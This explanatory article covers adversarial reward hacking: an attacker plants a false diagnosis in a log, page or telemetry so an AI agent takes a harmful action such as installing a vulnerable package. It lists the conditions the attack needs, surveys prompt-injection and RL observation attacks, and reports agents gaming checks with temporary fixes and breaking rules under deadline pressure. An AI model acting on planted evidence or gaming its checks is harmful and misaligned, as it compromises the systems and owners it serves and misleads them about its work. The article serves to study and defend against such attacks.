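# Adversarial reward hacking: steering an AI agent into harmful actions through what it observes

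## What is adversarial reward hacking?

Adversarial reward hacking is an attack on AI agents, which are AI systems that read information and take actions, often over many steps, to complete a task. The attacker plants false data where the agent will read it, so that a harmful action looks like a good way to reach the goal the agent already has. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems.

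Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle faults. Page requests start to fail, an alert goes off, and the agent opens the server's log, where the software records events. One of the error entries contains text from a stranger who has no password and no access to the shop's machines. The stranger sent a request through the public website, the request failed, and the software copied part of it into the error entry, as such software often does to help with debugging. In that text, the stranger gives a false cause for the failures and recommends going back to an older version of one of the shop's programs. The agent accepts the explanation and installs the older version, which has a known security hole that the stranger can now use to get in.

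*Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, gives this kind of downgrade as its example of the harm an agent can do while trying to do its job.

### The parts of an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan toward goals, handle tasks whose steps have uncertain results, and act on its surroundings, such as by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US government's standards agency, instead describes an agent by its components, which are at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for acting.

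An agent's objective is what its developers trained it to achieve or what its user told it to achieve. The shop's agent is meant to find the fault and fix it. An observation is a piece of data the agent receives while it works, and an observation channel is a source of such data, such as a log, a web page or a search result. The agent learns about the shop only through these channels. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. A very simple agent's policy may be a table with one row per situation. In current agents, the policy is stored in a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

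Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over the long run. An action that brings no reward now can still be a good one if it leads to reward later. The person who writes the reward rule usually wants something hard to measure, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, the shop's owner wants a healthy website, but a program can easily check only whether the alert has stopped.

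The shop's agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a log file itself, so the scaffolding does it. The scaffolding sends the model the task and everything the agent has gathered so far, and the model outputs a next step, such as a request to read a particular server's log. The scaffolding carries out the request (a "tool call"), adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model for another step. Pasquini and colleagues divide this loop into planning, execution and taking in the results. It ends when the agent has solved the task or has run out of steps or time. A repair agent usually starts from an alert and finishes with a diagnosis and a proposed fix, which goes either to an engineer or to another agent that applies it.

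Agents that operate a web browser run on the same loop. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that at each step the agent collects the content of the current page, including comments and advertisements, and sends it to the model together with the user's task. The model receives both the user's instructions and a stranger's comment as text, and has to work out how much weight each deserves.

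Developers may use rewards to train a language-model agent, but the deployed agent normally receives none and takes its objective from its instructions. For such agents, the "reward" in adversarial reward hacking is therefore a loose term, meaning roughly success at the task as far as the agent can tell.

### Specification gaming

The term "reward hacking" comes from an older problem that doesn't require an attacker. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call this reward hacking.

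The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat racing video game. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the racing well enough and included the game in an internal test of learning systems.

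The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. OpenAI said this happens because designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

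Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In both cases the learning algorithm worked well, but people had specified the wrong reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such flaws in the reward from cases caused by gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets the agent skip the challenge, but acknowledges that the line between the two is fuzzy.

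Language-model agents do this too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer anyway. *Incident-Arena* (2026) examines agents at incident repair and uses a language model to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Runs that score 0.85 or above count as exploits. In a typical exploit, the agent passes the checks without making the intended repair, for example through a temporary recovery when the task called for a durable fix. The shop's agent could do the same even if no stranger had touched the log.

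### The planted shortcut

Pasquini and colleagues extended this idea to include an attacker. They define "adversarial reward-hacking" as input that leads the agent to plausible but wrong conclusions about its task while leaving its overall goal intact. In their setting, the input goes into telemetry, which is the logs, performance measurements and request traces that a computer system records about itself. The input combines a believable explanation of the fault with a repair that fits the explanation, and the attacker's aim is to have the agent carry out that repair.

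The one difference from ordinary reward hacking that Pasquini and colleagues stress is intent. An ordinary agent stumbles on a flaw that was already in the environment or in a badly written reward. In the attack, "the shortcut is intentionally introduced by the adversary", as they write in the version for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The boat-racing equivalent would be a rival who put the three targets in the lagoon. The comparison is imperfect, since the boat really did collect its points and the shop's agent repairs nothing, but in both cases an adversary plants an easy answer and relies on the agent to act on it.

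The attacker can do this because the agent's objective is easy to guess. A repair agent, for example, looks for a cause and a fix. Pasquini and colleagues argue that agents built to finish tasks efficiently are quick to accept an answer in the expected form, and that an attacker who knows the general goal can exploit this without taking control of the agent. They tested this on repair agents that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both much less capable than the models of late 2026.

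The idea predates the name. The conference version credits earlier researchers who misled desktop-operating agents with pop-up windows, and others who tampered with the telemetry of network-defence agents trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) has since adopted the term and distinguishes the attack from ordinary reward hacking. It groups ordinary reward hacking with attacks that hijack an agent's objective, and describes the telemetry attack as manipulation of the material the agent operates on. The first grouping is slightly odd, since no attacker hijacked the boat's objective, but the description of the telemetry attack is accurate.

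### Commands and suggestions

Security researchers already called planting text in front of a language model prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The attacker may type the text to the model directly or leave it in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page, a document or an email. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls the indirect route agent hijacking. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares both forms to social engineering, in which a con artist talks people into things. In prompt injection, the con artist is a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

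An override injection openly tells the model to drop its task and do something else. Early attacks could be as simple as a Wikipedia article containing instructions for any AI that read it, and models often followed them. A task-aligned injection, a term from Shapira and colleagues, is written to look like help with the agent's existing task. Their examples imitate system notices, helpful suggestions and refinements of the user's request. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks it sees in practice have moved toward this style as models have become less likely to obey override injections.

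An order to abandon the job doesn't belong in a server log, so a filter, or the model itself, can look for it. A proposed repair is harder to detect because it is closer to what the agent is looking for. It should still look strange, because log entries record events and don't normally give advice, but no single phrase gives it away. OpenAI makes the general point that spotting such an input becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

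Adversarial reward hacking overlaps with prompt injection if prompt injection is defined broadly. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish the two, but they define prompt injection narrowly, as replacing the agent's task with another. Under OpenAI's wider definition, the stranger's log line is a task-aligned prompt injection, since the shop's owner never asked for an insecure program. The wider definition seems more useful for language-model agents, but it doesn't cover every case of adversarial reward hacking. A reinforcement learning agent that reads only sensor values or network measurements has no prompt to inject anything into, yet an attacker can still falsify what it reads.

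### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker can do and know. Here the attacker can only cause data to appear where the agent will read it, in a record or on a screen, and cannot alter the agent's weights, instructions or reward.

For repair agents, Pasquini and colleagues assume an outsider with no special access who does not know which model the agent runs on or which inputs the system records. The outsider cannot rewrite old log entries or change how the software logs. Ordinary use of the public site creates new entries, and some of them contain the outsider's words. The system is exposed if it meets three conditions:

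- it uses an AI agent for operations work
- it has a public interface
- at least one of its records includes information that came in through that interface

The third condition is almost always met, because a log without the details of failed requests would be of little use. The outsider also does not know whether a person will review the agent's proposal, so the planted repair has to look like one an engineer would approve. The researchers assume that the defender has never heard of this attack, which favours the attacker, but they also test systems that already run defences against prompt injection.

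Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions for browser agents. Their attacker cannot change the agent's code or the user's task and cannot see the agent's reasoning. The attacker can only use content that any stranger could put in front of an agent, such as comments, reviews, advertisements, emails and shared documents.

The damage depends on what the owner lets the agent do. OpenAI says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability of the agent's that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the shop, the stranger brought the source, and the owner had already provided the sink by giving the agent permission to replace software.

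Poisoning happens earlier than adversarial reward hacking, while the agent is still learning. NIST (2025) describes attackers who control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. An attacker who corrupts the reward during training also belongs in this group. Adversarial reward hacking happens after training that nobody has tampered with, and the only false information is in what the agent reads while doing its task.

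This attack combines two kinds of risk that official lists tend to separate, since the shop's agent was an uncompromised model reading adversarial data. NIST's notice of January 2026 lists adversarial data as one category of risk and uncompromised models that game their specifications as another. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a classification of threats, likewise has separate entries for specification gaming and prompt injection.

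To "coerce" an agent here means to steer it with false evidence, not threats. In OpenAI's comparison with a human customer service worker, one customer falsely claims that a refund never arrived, and another threatens harm unless the refund comes. Adversarial reward hacking works like the false claim. A worker who believes the claim pays the refund because paying what the company owes is part of the job.

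## How can an attacker steer an agent without changing its objective?

According to Kamenica (2019), most economists explain behaviour by preferences, technology and information. Someone who wants to change what people do can therefore pay or threaten them, make an action easier, or give them information. Kamenica calls giving information persuasion, and it was the only method available to the stranger who wrote in the shop's log. The agent kept its objective and its tools but formed a false belief about what was wrong.

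### The expected-score model

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can show exactly what the log line changed. Let s be the true state of the shop's system, for example one in which an outdated component is causing the failures. The agent can't see s directly. It sees an observation o, such as an alert and some log entries, and P(s | o) is the probability it gives to state s after seeing o. R(s, a) is how well action a serves the agent's objective if the state is s. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected score:

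> expected score of a = Σₛ P(s | o) × R(s, a)

In words, take the action's score in each possible state, multiply it by the probability of that state, and add up the results.

The attacker leaves the agent's objective R unchanged and writes part of the observation o. Corrupting the reward or rewriting the instructions would instead change R. Writing part of o changes P(s | o), the agent's belief about the state, which can change the action it ranks highest. Reinforcement learning researchers have formal models of the same situation, in which an attacker perturbs what the agent observes.

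This formula is a model of the agent's choice. It is useful if a language model tends to act as if it had done the calculation, even if it never does any of it or assigns a number to a cause.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's page requests are failing again and the agent has two options, which we'll score with invented numbers. Restarting the affected program is safe and scores 2 whatever the cause, because it usually gets the site working for a while. Installing a new package scores 10 if an outdated component is the cause, and −1 otherwise, for the wasted work. Before reading the log, the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that an outdated component is the cause, so installing has an expected score of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45. The agent therefore restarts the program.

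Now the agent finds a log line that attributes the incident to an outdated component. How much this should change the agent's estimate depends on how much more often such a line appears when it is true than when it is false. Say the agent assumes that the line appears in 3% of incidents with an outdated component and in 0.1% of the others, a ratio of 30. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio. The odds start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and rise to about 1.58, which is a probability of about 61%. At that probability, installing scores about 5.7, so the agent switches to it.

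A much weaker line would also have made installing beat restarting. That happens once the probability passes 3/11, or about 27%, which requires a likelihood ratio above about 7.1.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its 0.1% figure is wrong because it leaves out people who write such lines on purpose. Suppose an attacker plants one in 1% of incidents, whatever the real cause. The line then appears in about 4% of incidents with an outdated component and about 1.1% of the others. The ratio falls to about 3.6, the probability of an outdated component to about 16%, and the score for installing to about 0.8, so the agent sticks with the restart. About 80% of such lines would be planted, because genuine ones appear in only about 0.25% of all incidents.

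The better choice depends on how often attackers write these lines:

| Incidents with a planted line | Ratio | Probability of an outdated component | Score for installing | Better action | Share of such lines that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 61% | 5.7 | Install | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15.5 | 45% | 3.9 | Install | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 | 16% | 0.8 | Restart | 80% |
| All | 1 | 5% | −0.45 | Restart | Over 99% |

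The tipping point is about one planted line in 270 incidents. If every incident has a planted line, the line carries no information, and a careful agent goes back to a 5% probability that the component is to blame. A trusting agent would go to 61% every time, although the component was to blame in only one incident in twenty. This can't happen to the decision makers in Kamenica's theory, because they understand how their information is produced. A sender can still influence them, but their updated probabilities have to average out to their starting probability.

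The score of −1 is also too high, because it covers only wasted work, and a package chosen by an attacker could give the attacker control of the whole server. If that outcome scores −100 and every planted line leads to it, one planted line in 10,000 incidents lowers the score for installing to about 1.6, below the score for restarting. The objective hasn't changed here either. The owner would always have hated a break-in, but the trusting agent gave that possibility no weight.

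So the agent's mistake is in how it weighs the evidence. To do that properly, it has to know who could have written the evidence. If the same words came from a record that only the shop's engineers could write to, planted lines would be very rare, and installing the package could be the right decision.

### How well the model fits language models

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, read as a degree of belief, could predict what a language model would do. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly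 80 to 95% of the time. These models also nearly followed a rule of acting whenever the number passed a threshold, as the shop's agent does at 27%. Weaker models were much noisier. The study tested only one-off decisions, whereas a repair agent makes a long series of decisions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. If a false log line raises an agent's estimate of the chance that a repair will work, the agent should become more willing to carry it out.

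Models are less reliable at updating on evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments and compared their probabilities with the exact answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models drifted far from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on a harder version by writing and running code.

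That is less reassuring for the shop than it sounds, because Filbry and colleagues told the models exactly how likely each result was under each hypothesis. A repair agent has to estimate how often strangers write false diagnoses in its log, and the outcome of the worked example depended on that number. If its estimate is wrong, the agent could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still install the package.

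The attack may work even if the agent doesn't update its beliefs in a Bayesian way. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "framing" for a message that affects beliefs in a possibly non-Bayesian way, which allows for wording that changes an agent's beliefs more than its content justifies. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also points out that different preferences can explain the same choice if the beliefs differ too, so an engineer who sees only that the agent installed the package can't tell whether it had a bad objective or a false belief.

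### Judging the source

Courts often deal with unreliable sources. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) includes a witness's credibility as a separate quantity in the calculation. Testimony from a credible witness raises the probability of what the witness says, while testimony from a discredited one should have little or no effect. For the shop's agent, the equivalent quantity is the probability that a stranger wrote the line.

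An agent can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to an earlier benchmark called Learn2Discern. The worked example shows the first failure. Language models are also prone to the second, so telling an agent that its log is unreliable may not stop it from relying on the log.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows this with multiple-choice questions. The experimenters gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model hints from a source and stated how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hints deserve no weight. If the source is right less often than that, a hint is a reason to avoid the answer it names. Both models still moved towards the hinted answer when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower. The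 experimenters also showed that a simple training reward for following hints can produce a response to an uninformative source, which is one way a model could learn to do this.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the shop's in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, where "provenance" means where a piece of data came from. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, and added a claim that pointed to a wrong choice, labelled either trusted or untrusted. On a log-odds scale, the claim lowered the models' support for the correct choice by 2.08 with the trusted label and by 1.10 with the untrusted one. Labelling the claim untrusted instead of trusted therefore removed a little less than half of its effect.

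Few of these shifts were large enough to change what the models did. When Liao and colleagues changed the label on a misleading claim from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. An explicit policy about which sources may settle a decision helped more, cutting errors with untrusted claims from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of that gain came from two of the five models, and one didn't benefit. The prompt supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would work out for itself which log fields a stranger could have filled in.

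*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a small test on phone agents. A small Qwen model had to share an approved paragraph and ignore another that contained an injection. With labels identifying the approved paragraph, the model made no wrong choices in 24 trials. Without labels, the same model had picked the attacker's target in 10 out of 10 trials and in 28 out of 40, but those trials used a different set-up, so the comparison is loose. A real phone also wouldn't supply such labels, according to the paper.

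Someone therefore has to collect the information first. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that operators record the source, author and freshness of every document an agent retrieves. For a log, operators would have to record these details for each field, because one entry can contain both a timestamp from the shop's own software and a sentence from a stranger.

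### What the attacker needs

An attack of this kind depends on five conditions, which correspond to parts of the model:

- a writable channel, so that the attacker supplies some of o
- a guessable objective, so that the attacker knows roughly what scores well under R
- a plausible story, which raises the probability of a state in which the harmful action looks good
- an available harmful action, which the agent can carry out or recommend to someone who can
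- no independent check that would expose the story before anyone acts on it

Removing any one of these conditions should stop the attack or make its success depend on luck. For example, filtering out untrusted data removes the attacker's channel to the agent. The objective is the hardest to hide from the attacker.

The false information has to fit the agent's task. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced their false diagnoses with ten standard override injections, none succeeded. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests one reason. An agent may refuse a planted instruction because it recognises it as illegitimate, but it may also ignore one simply because it is unrelated to its current task. An agent that is looking for a diagnosis does not dismiss a false one as irrelevant.

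*It's a TRAP!* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, gives a clear example. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative reviews from a website when it encountered a fake notice that seemed to block the page. In its written reasoning, the model treated accepting the notice as a step towards seeing the full reviews, and it clicked. The same model resisted a differently framed attack on a related task.

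*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) builds several of the conditions into attacks on coding agents. The planted request follows from the agent's current task and looks like the next step. It calls for something the agent can do, such as sending an email, and presents an optional action as necessary. The supporting claims are about deadlines or policies that the agent can't check, so it must either believe them or refuse the request. The shop's agent, by contrast, could look up the component's version number. But a true version number would only confirm that the component is old, not that its age caused the failures or that the recommended package is safe.

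### Eagerness and skill

The worked example shows how an agent's eagerness to finish, which Pasquini and colleagues partly blame for the attack, could help the attacker. If the owner doubles the score for a full fix from 10 to 20, installing the package beats restarting once the agent thinks the line is about 14% likely to be true. The careful agent, which had lowered its estimate to 16%, now installs the package. It still weighs the evidence correctly, but it has more to gain if the line is true.

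Time pressure also increases the penalty for checking. With the original scores, a test that settled the cause would raise the expected score of the trusting agent at 61% from 5.7 to about 6.9, because the agent could install when that was right and restart when it wasn't. The test is worth running if the delay lowers the score by less than about 1.2. If the penalty for downtime is steep enough, the agent will act on the stranger's word without running the test.

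Agents cut corners under this sort of pressure even without an attacker. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that tight deadlines, small budgets and unreliable tools lead agents to put the task ahead of safety rules, even when the user has asked for nothing harmful. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the task's incentives were enough to produce violation rates between 10.1% and 29.5% in eight models when neither the user nor any other character asked them to break a rule. These results concern the drive to finish rather than false evidence, but an attacker who adds false evidence starts with an agent already inclined to finish the task.

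Greater capability can make an agent harder or easier to steer. A more capable model is more likely to notice that an error log doesn't normally give advice, and is better able to check whether a claim is true. But it may also be better at finding the attacker's line among thousands of log entries, following its technical argument and carrying out the repair it recommends. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o. Even so, 82.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 when it ran in Flash, an agent design that adds supervision of the agent's workflow.

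General tests of prompt injection find only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked 19 models, and the average success rate ranged from 3.2% for the most resistant to 41.9% for the least. The correlation between success rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, where −1 would mean that attack success fell in a straight line as scores rose. A public attack competition found a similar correlation of −0.31, but it covered too few models to rule out chance for a correlation this weak.

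*AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents' interactions in a controlled way and measured how much their performance fell. On average, the three most capable of its ten models lost less than half as much performance as the others. But on one benchmark, the losses of two DeepSeek models differed more than tenfold, although the models were only one point apart on a capability index.

How developers train a model seems to matter more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report on the competition, concludes this from comparing model families. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more resistant.

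## What have attacks on reinforcement learning agents shown?

Researchers began attacking reinforcement learning agents in 2017, before the experiments on language-model agents, starting with agents trained to play video games. Most of these attacks only make an agent worse at its task. A smaller group makes the agent do something specific that the attacker chose. These are closer to what happened at the shop, where the stranger needed the agent to install a particular program.

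### Altering what the agent sees

Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to interfere with a trained reinforcement learning agent by altering its observations (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017). They took the idea from research on image classifiers, where a slight change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. They trained agents on four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, with three learning algorithms, then altered each screen image before it reached the trained agent. Their method calculates how each pixel affects the network's relative score for its top-ranked action, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this score.

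In many cases, changes too small to survive being stored in the usual 8-bit image format cut the agent's score by half or more. Another version of the attack changed only a few pixels, but by a lot. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Alterations calculated for one agent often worked on another trained for the same game, so the attacker didn't need the victim's network. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less.

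The fake ball is a bit like a planted log entry, but the invisible changes work differently. They exploit the way a network turns numbers into actions, and a person looking at the same image would see nothing false in it. The attacker also has to alter the image between the screen and the network, which requires far more access than the stranger had in the shop example. The attack succeeds if the agent makes any bad move, so the attacker doesn't have to steer it into a particular one.

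The timing of an attack matters. In Pong, an agent's choice of move makes little difference while the ball is far from its paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore altered the image only when the agent strongly preferred one move to another. This lowered the agent's score as much as altering every image did, although they intervened in only about a quarter of the steps.

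### Luring an agent to a chosen outcome

Lin and colleagues also built an "enchanting attack", which leads the agent to a game state the attacker has chosen in advance. A video-prediction model forecasts the screens that different series of moves would produce, and a planner picks the series that ends closest to the target. The attacker alters the current image so that the agent makes the first planned move, then looks at the real result and plans again. In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent to the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the forecasts were poorer. The experimenters picked the targets at random, so the agents didn't end up anywhere especially harmful.

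In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) let the attacker choose a goal instead of a destination. In their motivating example, altered sensor readings make a self-driving vehicle deliver goods to the attacker instead of a sorting centre. They tested the idea on eight Pong agents trained to win. The attacker's goal was to make the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not this won the point. The researchers placed a second network in front of each agent to alter its images, and trained that network while leaving the agent's weights unchanged.

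The agents normally hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a by-product of trying to win. When they saw altered images, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch for that purpose.

This experiment comes closest of the early ones to adversarial reward hacking. Each agent's network estimated how much reward every possible move would eventually bring, and the agent made the move with the highest estimate. The altered images changed those estimates so that the attacker's move had the highest one, though the estimates were still supposed to measure winning at Pong. The shop's agent made the same kind of mistake when it gave the highest expected score to installing the stranger's program.

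The resemblance is limited because Tretschk and colleagues needed full access to the victim's network to train the second network, and they assumed the attacker could alter everything the agent saw. They also didn't give the agent a false explanation. Their alterations were visible as noise but too faint to bother a human player.

### The state-adversarial model

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added an adversary that shows the agent a false state ŝ in place of the true state s. The adversary must choose ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such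 as the positions within the error range of a car's GPS. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s, so a car given a false position can steer into a wall.

For a fixed policy π, the result under the strongest possible adversary satisfies this equation:

> V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

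V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The false state ŝ appears only in the policy term, where the agent picks its action. The equation extends the expected-score model to a long series of decisions.

An agent that performs perfectly without an adversary can fail completely when an adversary changes what it observes. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which an adversary swaps the appearance of two states and disguises the third as one of them. The policy that was best without the adversary then earns nothing, while an agent that acts at random does as well as before. They also prove that an agent that looks only at its current observation may have no best policy against an adversary, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

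A year later the same group showed how to find the strongest adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats a fixed agent as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the false state it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the strongest adversary is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the attacker can solve by trial and error without seeing inside the agent's network.

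The simplest demonstration by Zhang and colleagues uses no neural network. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target and avoid traps, using a table that lists the best action for each cell. The adversary can only make the agent's position appear one cell away from where it really is, but that is enough to make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. The table is correct, but the agent keeps looking up the wrong row. So the weakness doesn't come only from quirks of neural networks, and a more accurate network wouldn't necessarily remove it. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a robust policy for the same grid, which relies on past observations as well as the current one.

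They then trained adversaries against simulated walking robots. An earlier strong attack had brought the robots to a halt, with less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned adversary made them move backwards, which earned a large negative reward. The attacker had sought only the lowest possible reward, not any particular behaviour, and moving backwards happened to produce it.

### From low scores to chosen behaviour

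*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the adversary's reward in this method can be any reward the attacker chooses, not just the reverse of the agent's.

Even an attacker who only wants a low score may do better by steering the agent towards specific actions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid where the best and worst routes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attack that disrupts the agent at every step would push it off the worst route at that cell. To lower the score, the paper's method first trains a "deceptive policy" to earn as little as possible, then alters the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

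In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that aims for a behaviour the attacker chooses, rather than for low reward. Their example is a robot that collects coins in a room that also contains a bomb. Minimising the robot's reward will keep it away from the coins, but may never steer it into the bomb, even if that is the harm the attacker wants.

The method starts with pairs of short recordings, each pair labelled to show which recording is closer to what the attacker wants. It uses these comparisons to train an "intention policy" that carries out the wanted behaviour. At the same time, it trains an adversary to alter the victim's observations, within a small limit, until the victim's actions match the intention policy's. In the experiments, a program supplied 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons per task.

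The victims were simulated robot arms, each trained for one job. The attack made them do the opposite, such as closing a window that the arm had learned to open, in 77.5% to 99% of trials across eight tasks. Randomly altering the observations succeeded in at most 5.5% of trials. These rates are averages, and results varied, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the window-opening task. Without the intention policy, success at reversing two tap-turning tasks fell from 84% to zero and from 95% to 13%.

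The result from Bai and colleagues is the strongest evidence in the older series that an attacker can pick an agent's behaviour through its observations alone. But like Tretschk and colleagues, they let the attacker rewrite those observations directly.

### Opponents that act only through their own moves

Few real attackers can edit an agent's observations directly. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but can't change the pixels it records. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could disrupt an agent just by acting in a shared environment, so that the agent receives accurate but damaging observations.

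Gleave and colleagues used two-player contests between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker to cross a line. In another, a kicker shoots at a goalkeeper. Two more are sumo matches, one between humanoid bodies and one between four-legged "ants". Other researchers had already trained the players for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze one player as the victim and trained a new opponent against it. The opponent could see the victim's actions but not its weights, and was rewarded only for winning. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had needed.

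The new blocker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position and stay there rather than block the runner. The runner still failed to get past in 86% of contests, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the match, the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against the other two victims, the kneeling opponent did worse than a normal one.

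The successful opponents had found particular positions that set off bad actions in the victims. Consistent with this, activity inside the victims' networks was well outside the range that normal opponents produced. Gleave and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar behavior alone was enough, using opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo contests, but 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts.

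In their most informative control, they kept the victim runner from seeing the blocker by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value from a typical start. As expected, this handicapped the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversarial blocker, the same runner won 99% of the time.

Blinding the runner helped it, so the adversary was winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in the way. What the runner saw was accurate, since there really was a robot lying on the floor, but its policy responded badly. This differs from the shop example, where the agent responded sensibly to false information.

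The blocker's access is more like that of the stranger in the shop example. The stranger wrote in the log by making an ordinary web request, and the blocker changed what the runner saw by making ordinary moves. The blocker's aim is less like the stranger's, because the blocker was rewarded for any kind of failure by the runner.

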